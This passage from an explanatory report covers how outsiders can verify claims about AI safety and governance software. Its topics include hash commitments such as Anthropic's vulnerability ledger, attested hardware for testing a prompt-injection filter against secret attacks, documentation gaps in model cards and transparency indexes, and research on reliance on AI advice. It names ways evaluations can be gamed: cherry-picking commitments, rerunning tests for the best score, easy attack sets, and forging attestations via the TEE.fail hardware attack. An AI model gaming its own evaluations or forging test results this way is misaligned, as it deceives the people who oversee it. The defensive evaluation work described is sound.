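Illinois has a stronger requirement in SB 315, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Under a legal duty, developers can't decline an audit, but if they still pick and pay the auditor, Bak-Coleman's objections about jobs and repeat business apply just as much.

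### Committing to a secret with a hash

Outsiders can check some claims later without relying on someone who has seen the evidence. For example, the gateway's maker wants to prove in September that it had a full account of the file-name flaw in May, but it can't publish the account while customers are still exposed to the flaw.

1. The maker writes the full account, *m*, and adds a long random number, *r*.
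2. It computes the hash *c* = H(*r*, *m*) and publishes *c*. Nobody can work back from the hash to the account.
3. Customers and archives save copies of the hash, so that the maker can't quietly replace it.
4. In September, once customers have updated, the maker publishes *r* and *m*.
5. Anyone can compute the hash again. If it equals *c*, the maker has not changed a word since May.

The random number keeps outsiders from guessing short messages. If the maker committed to the sentence "The filter caught 91 of 100 attacks" without one, an outsider could instantly hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matches. A random number of at least 128 bits makes guessing infeasible.

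Anthropic used this method on a large scale when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have been irresponsible. They instead published hashes of some of the reports and promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the affected party. They also acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about what is in a file, which "could be empty".

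Those few hashes have grown into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). An entry begins as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the status and severity ratings after it has told the software's maintainers. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and normally publishes the file behind the hash.

A commitment doesn't prove that a finding is true. Anthropic says it reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers, but it sent 3,225 of them without having an outside security firm check them, and it warns that these may include false positives. Readers can confirm a finding only after the reveal, by following the steps to reproduce it or looking for a patch. At the time of Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched 629 of the vulnerabilities.

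Anthropic explains that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. The hash therefore proves possession of the hashed material only from the time someone outside Anthropic saved a copy of the hash.

A dishonest maker could also commit to 101 sentences, one for each possible score, and later open only the flattering one. Readers therefore need to see every commitment, including those the maker never opens. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic promises never to remove a hash and says it marks withdrawn or duplicate entries. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash, the date and the fact that it was withdrawn.

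Publishing a hash also doesn't guarantee that the finding behind it will be revealed on time. About three weeks after the ledger appeared, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported ten findings that were still unrevealed after 90 days, though Anthropic's policy allows extensions. Garrity also noticed that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, the one catalogued flaw that Anthropic's original announcement had attributed to the model. That flaw was on the dashboard by November. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone could have made the same observations, which is an advantage of publishing the ledger.

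### Testing a secret filter with secret attacks

A hash keeps a document secret until its owner reveals it, but sometimes neither side ever wants to reveal anything. The gateway's maker won't hand over its e-mail filter, and a testing company won't hand over its collection of attacks, because the maker could train the filter on them.

The test can run inside attested hardware, which is a processor with a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor also has a built-in key for signing a statement about which program is running in that area. Apple's devices check a similar statement before they send data to Private Cloud Compute.

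1. Both sides read the source code of a small test program, agree on it and record its hash.
2. The processor loads the program into the protected area. The tester sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the program's hash together with that number. Each side checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's public key, and the hash against the one they agreed on.
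4. The maker sends the filter and the tester sends the attacks, each encrypted so that only the protected program can read them.
5. The program runs the attacks and releases a signed result: the number that got through, the hash of the filter and the hash of the attack collection.

If the hardware is sound, this proves that the agreed program ran that filter against those attacks and produced that result. A buyer who trusts the tester's choice of attacks therefore doesn't have to trust the maker to calculate the result correctly. If the maker lets the retailer compute a hash of the copy on its own server, the retailer can also compare it with the hash of the tested filter.

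The result doesn't show whether the attacks were difficult. Fifty easy ones would produce a high score with a valid signature. It also doesn't show how many times the maker ran the test. A maker could adjust the filter, try again twenty times and publish the best score, so the two sides should agree on a limit or have the program record every run. The released numbers can also reveal secrets. A tester that could submit one attack at a time would learn which ones got past the filter, so the program should release only totals for large batches.

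This method assumes that the hardware is secure, but researchers have broken it. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing under 1,000 dollars, connected to a server's memory, to extract keys that Intel's protected hardware uses to sign these statements. With such a key, someone could sign a result for a test that never took place. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the maker and the tester should rent the machine from a company with no stake in the score.

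## What published documents leave out and whether readers use them

Outsiders can use hashes and protected hardware to check a claim only if the maker has published it. Several groups have counted what AI developers leave out of published documents, mostly those about models. Other researchers have tested experimentally whether people act on what such documents contain.

### Missing limitations sections

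The best-known count covers Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) searched the 32,111 model cards that were on the platform in October 2022 for keywords that mark the standard sections. About 74 percent had a section on training, but only 17.4 percent had one on limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39 percent had a limitations section. More than half of the models on the platform had no card.

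These figures are dated, since they predate ChatGPT. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67 percent of the models on Hugging Face had a card by August 2025, with a median length of about 238 words. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reviewed 18 popular cards and found that 12 covered intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. This is weak evidence of improvement, because that category is broader than limitations alone and, with only 18 cards, the 95 percent interval runs from about 44 to 84 percent.

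A limitations section can also contain very little. Among the top 100 cards that had one, 89 percent included a disclaimer there, such as a statement that the model was not meant for production use. Readers of such a disclaimer know to be careful but don't learn how the model fails, and critics could object that the developer is shifting responsibility onto users.

### Scores for companies and agents

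The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the companies behind large AI models disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), was published in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which range from training data to a model's effects after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers collected the information on the other six. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

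The scores behind the 17-point drop aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Agents are closer to governance software. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (February 2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, using public sources up to the end of 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. Information was missing for 17 percent of all entries and for 56 percent of those on safety. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Only four agents had a system card about the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

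Business platforms did worst, with 66 percent of their safety entries empty, compared with 44 percent for chat products. For its Breeze Agents, for example, HubSpot lists compliance certificates and names the firm that carried out a penetration test, but publishes neither the method nor the results. When an entry is empty, the public can't check any test results, though the company may have run tests and shared the results only with customers who signed a confidentiality agreement.

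Two other projects scored safety practices and commitments. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades cover conduct, including military uses of AI, as well as disclosure. Even the "information sharing" category counts whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which has little to do with what the company discloses about its products.

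*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the documents in which 12 companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore consists of commitments that a competitor has already made, even if nuclear power is an unfair standard for such a young industry. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage.

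Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time, and that without change logs, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change was justified.

A company's rank depends on the questions asked. Anthropic came first in both of these projects but placed only in the middle group of Wan and colleagues' index, which has many more questions about data and computing power.

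### The closest study of governance tools

No study appears to have measured trust documents specifically for AI governance software. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, came closest. It covered "AI governance tools", a term that includes questionnaires and written guidance as well as software. Most of the tools reviewed were ones that governments and international organisations had published or catalogued, and the research ended in October 2023.

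More than 38 percent of the tools reviewed mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that academic studies had found problematic. Often the problem was that a tool applied a measure outside the context it was designed for, much as Workado applied an accuracy figure for academic text to everyday writing. Documentation was often minimal, and some tools lacked things buyers expect with ordinary products, such as complete labelling or a way to get redress.

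The 38 percent figure can't be applied to products like the example gateway. Few of the reviewed tools would have checked an agent's actions as they happened, and the review predates most of today's agents. But its warning that a flawed governance tool can create false confidence still applies, so somebody has to evaluate the tool as well as the AI system it is meant to govern.

A better study for this purpose might take 50 governance products, record whether the documents for each contain the six parts of a guarantee, and then try to break one guarantee per product. The last step would be the most expensive, but without it the researchers would learn only which makers write the most complete documents.

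### What a completeness score misses

Suppose a researcher scores two gateways on a ten-item checklist. The first maker fills in all ten items but falsely claims in one that the gateway reloads its policy after every upgrade. The second maker fills in only four, all accurately, and in one of them warns operators to reload the policy themselves. The first gateway scores 10 and the second scores 4, but the furniture retailer would be safer with the second.

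Similarly, the limitations page for Microsoft's toolkit recommended privilege rings that were still placeholders. A reviewer using a checklist would have marked isolation as covered. Performance claims can be wrong too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed for their models and how the models performed when others deployed them.

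Makers can also fill in the expected sections without describing their own product. Winecoff and Bogen report that staff under time pressure sometimes reuse text from another system's documentation. In the Hugging Face data, 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact appeared to come from automated model-building tools, with wording that exactly matched the tools' templates. This is harmless for a carbon figure the tool has calculated, but a limitations section produced the same way would look complete and could be identical for every product.

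Still, a checklist can get companies to disclose new information. For the 2024 transparency index, they did so on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The most useful items are those a maker can't answer truthfully without doing the work. A maker can answer "Do you test for prompt injection?" with one word, but to answer "How many attacks did you try on the current version, and how many succeeded?" it has to run a test or make up figures that somebody could later expose as false.

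### Whether stated limits change reliance

Even an accurate document does little good if people rely on the system as they did before. Researchers distinguish overreliance, which is accepting a system's wrong answers, from underreliance, which is rejecting its right ones. A warning can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

| | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 16 | 10 |
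| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 4 | 14 |
| Total mistakes by the user | 20 | 24 |

The warning works if the only measure is overreliance, but the user makes more mistakes overall. (If a wrong answer costs much more than a rejected right one, the warning may still be worthwhile.)

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with advice from an AI. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally didn't improve people's judgement of when to rely on the advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on it badly.

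Describing a specific limitation may affect readers' trust more than a general disclaimer does. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in Britain to rate an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each participant received one of five introductions to the system, one of which added that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the result a great deal, even though the lesion was the same. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's trust matched the system's performance, and only in their ratings of individual cases. The cases people saw explained much more of the variation. The study measured self-reported trust, so it doesn't show whether people would have followed the system's advice.

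Accuracy figures seem to help people choose between systems. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had participants perform tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. When they could see each system's accuracy, they mostly avoided the poor ones, although this helped less when most of the systems were poor. Seeing accuracy didn't change how often they delegated. Participants who saw complete information about quality still delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and they did about 20 percent worse than if they had delegated everything.

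A published performance figure can also make people rely on a system more, whether or not the figure justifies it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which information about a system's accuracy made people rely on it more, while stated uncertainty could make them rely on it less. If a maker advertises that its software "blocks 98 percent of attacks", some operators will probably drop other precautions.

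*The Transparency Trap* (2026) goes further and argues that fixed disclaimers can make people overconfident. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. The 52 respondents were mostly young and highly educated and rated their own trust, and the study didn't measure whether they had read the disclaimer.

Most of these participants were members of the public doing short online tasks, and none was configuring a gateway. They also had few ways to act on what they learned. Someone who reads that an AI "can make mistakes" still doesn't know which answer is wrong, but an operator who reads that a product fails open by default can change the setting once and stay protected even after forgetting the warning. The accuracy figures in Erlei and colleagues' experiment probably worked because participants could similarly act on them, by picking another system. Disclosed limitations that readers can act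 on should therefore change behaviour more than the disclaimer studies suggest, but nobody seems to have tested this on operators.

### How closely professionals read

Many AI practitioners only skim documentation before asking for a meeting, according to the studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed. In one study, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted than those without it, who often recognised the same concerns when a researcher asked. Both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan.

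These practitioners weren't buying security products, so this is only indirect evidence about buyers. If the retailer's buyers behave the same way, they will skim the security model and then ask the maker for a call. That is reasonable if the maker has knowledgeable staff to answer their questions. A small company that downloads a free gateway may have nobody to ask about what the document omits or leaves unclear.

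*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card with a full report on an AI system's impact, in a study of 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public. On average, people who used the card finished their tasks sooner and did better work. The gateway's maker could therefore put its guarantees, assumptions and most serious limitations on one page and link to the rest.

There is also some evidence that documentation affects which products people choose. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and selected 92 similar models for comparison. They estimated the effect as

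(change in downloads of the 42 models) − (change in downloads of the 92 models),

so that a general rise in downloads wouldn't count as an effect of the cards. Weekly downloads rose moderately over the following three weeks. This gives makers a commercial reason to write documentation, but it doesn't show that anyone read the part about limitations. The cards may simply have made the models look better maintained.

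### Mandated disclosure and expert readers

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the general case against compulsory disclosure in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*. Lawmakers like requiring disclosure because it costs them little and few people oppose it. But people often don't read what they receive, and those who do may not understand it or be able to use it. A single document can be too long to absorb, and people receive far too many of them. Shortening the documents helps with the first problem much more than the second.

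The furniture retailer has both problems. If it uses 60 software products and needs two hours to read the security documents for each, reading them all carefully once takes 120 hours, or three working weeks. The documents then change with new releases.

Economists argue that makers might not need to be compelled to publish. Suppose three gateways block 99, 90 and 60 percent of attacks, and no maker publishes its figure. Buyers assume each gateway blocks the average, 83 percent, so the maker of the best one gains by publishing. Buyers then expect 75 percent from the other two, so the second maker gains by publishing too. If the third stays silent, buyers infer that its gateway blocks 60 percent.

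Erlei and colleagues point out that real markets often don't work this way, because sellers disclose selectively, obscure bad news or make their products hard to compare. The argument also requires buyers to notice when a seller leaves something out and hold it against the seller. Most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index became widely used without any published safety results, so buyers evidently don't penalize silence much. That is a reason to require disclosure, even if few buyers will read it.

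Required disclosure has worked in some simpler markets. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Published health care ratings also changed what providers did, but some responded by selecting their patients. A gateway's maker could similarly choose easy attacks for its tests.

The main reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that a document can protect people who never read it if an expert reads it and passes on the important parts. For example, an inspector examines a restaurant's kitchen and gives it a grade, which diners can use without reading the inspection report. AI already has many such intermediaries. These include the indexes and PC Gamer, which turned Microsoft's support page into a warning for ordinary users. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns AI laboratories' documents into trading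 cards so that people can compare models and see gaps in the reporting.

One close reader among the gateway's 400 customers is enough to spot a serious problem, just as one careless customer is enough to leak a confidential document. But the other 399 benefit only if that reader speaks up or the maker fixes the problem for everyone.

Intermediaries such as journalists and independent researchers also need access to the evidence. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, found that public documentation had improved unevenly while companies increasingly shared information privately. Private disclosure may inform a regulator or a large customer, but intermediaries can't report information they haven't seen. They also have little reason to study an obscure product with 40 customers, and some have conflicts of interest,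 such as selling a competing product.

Even a perfect intermediary can't tell the retailer whether its agent has a second route to the payment system. Experts can examine guarantees and test results on everyone's behalf, but each operator has to check the assumptions on its own network. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is therefore most serious for assumptions. The maker can reduce its dependence on readers by building the check into the installation. For example, the installer could query the payment system for all accounts that can issue refunds, and not finish until an engineer has removed or explained every account except the gateway's.
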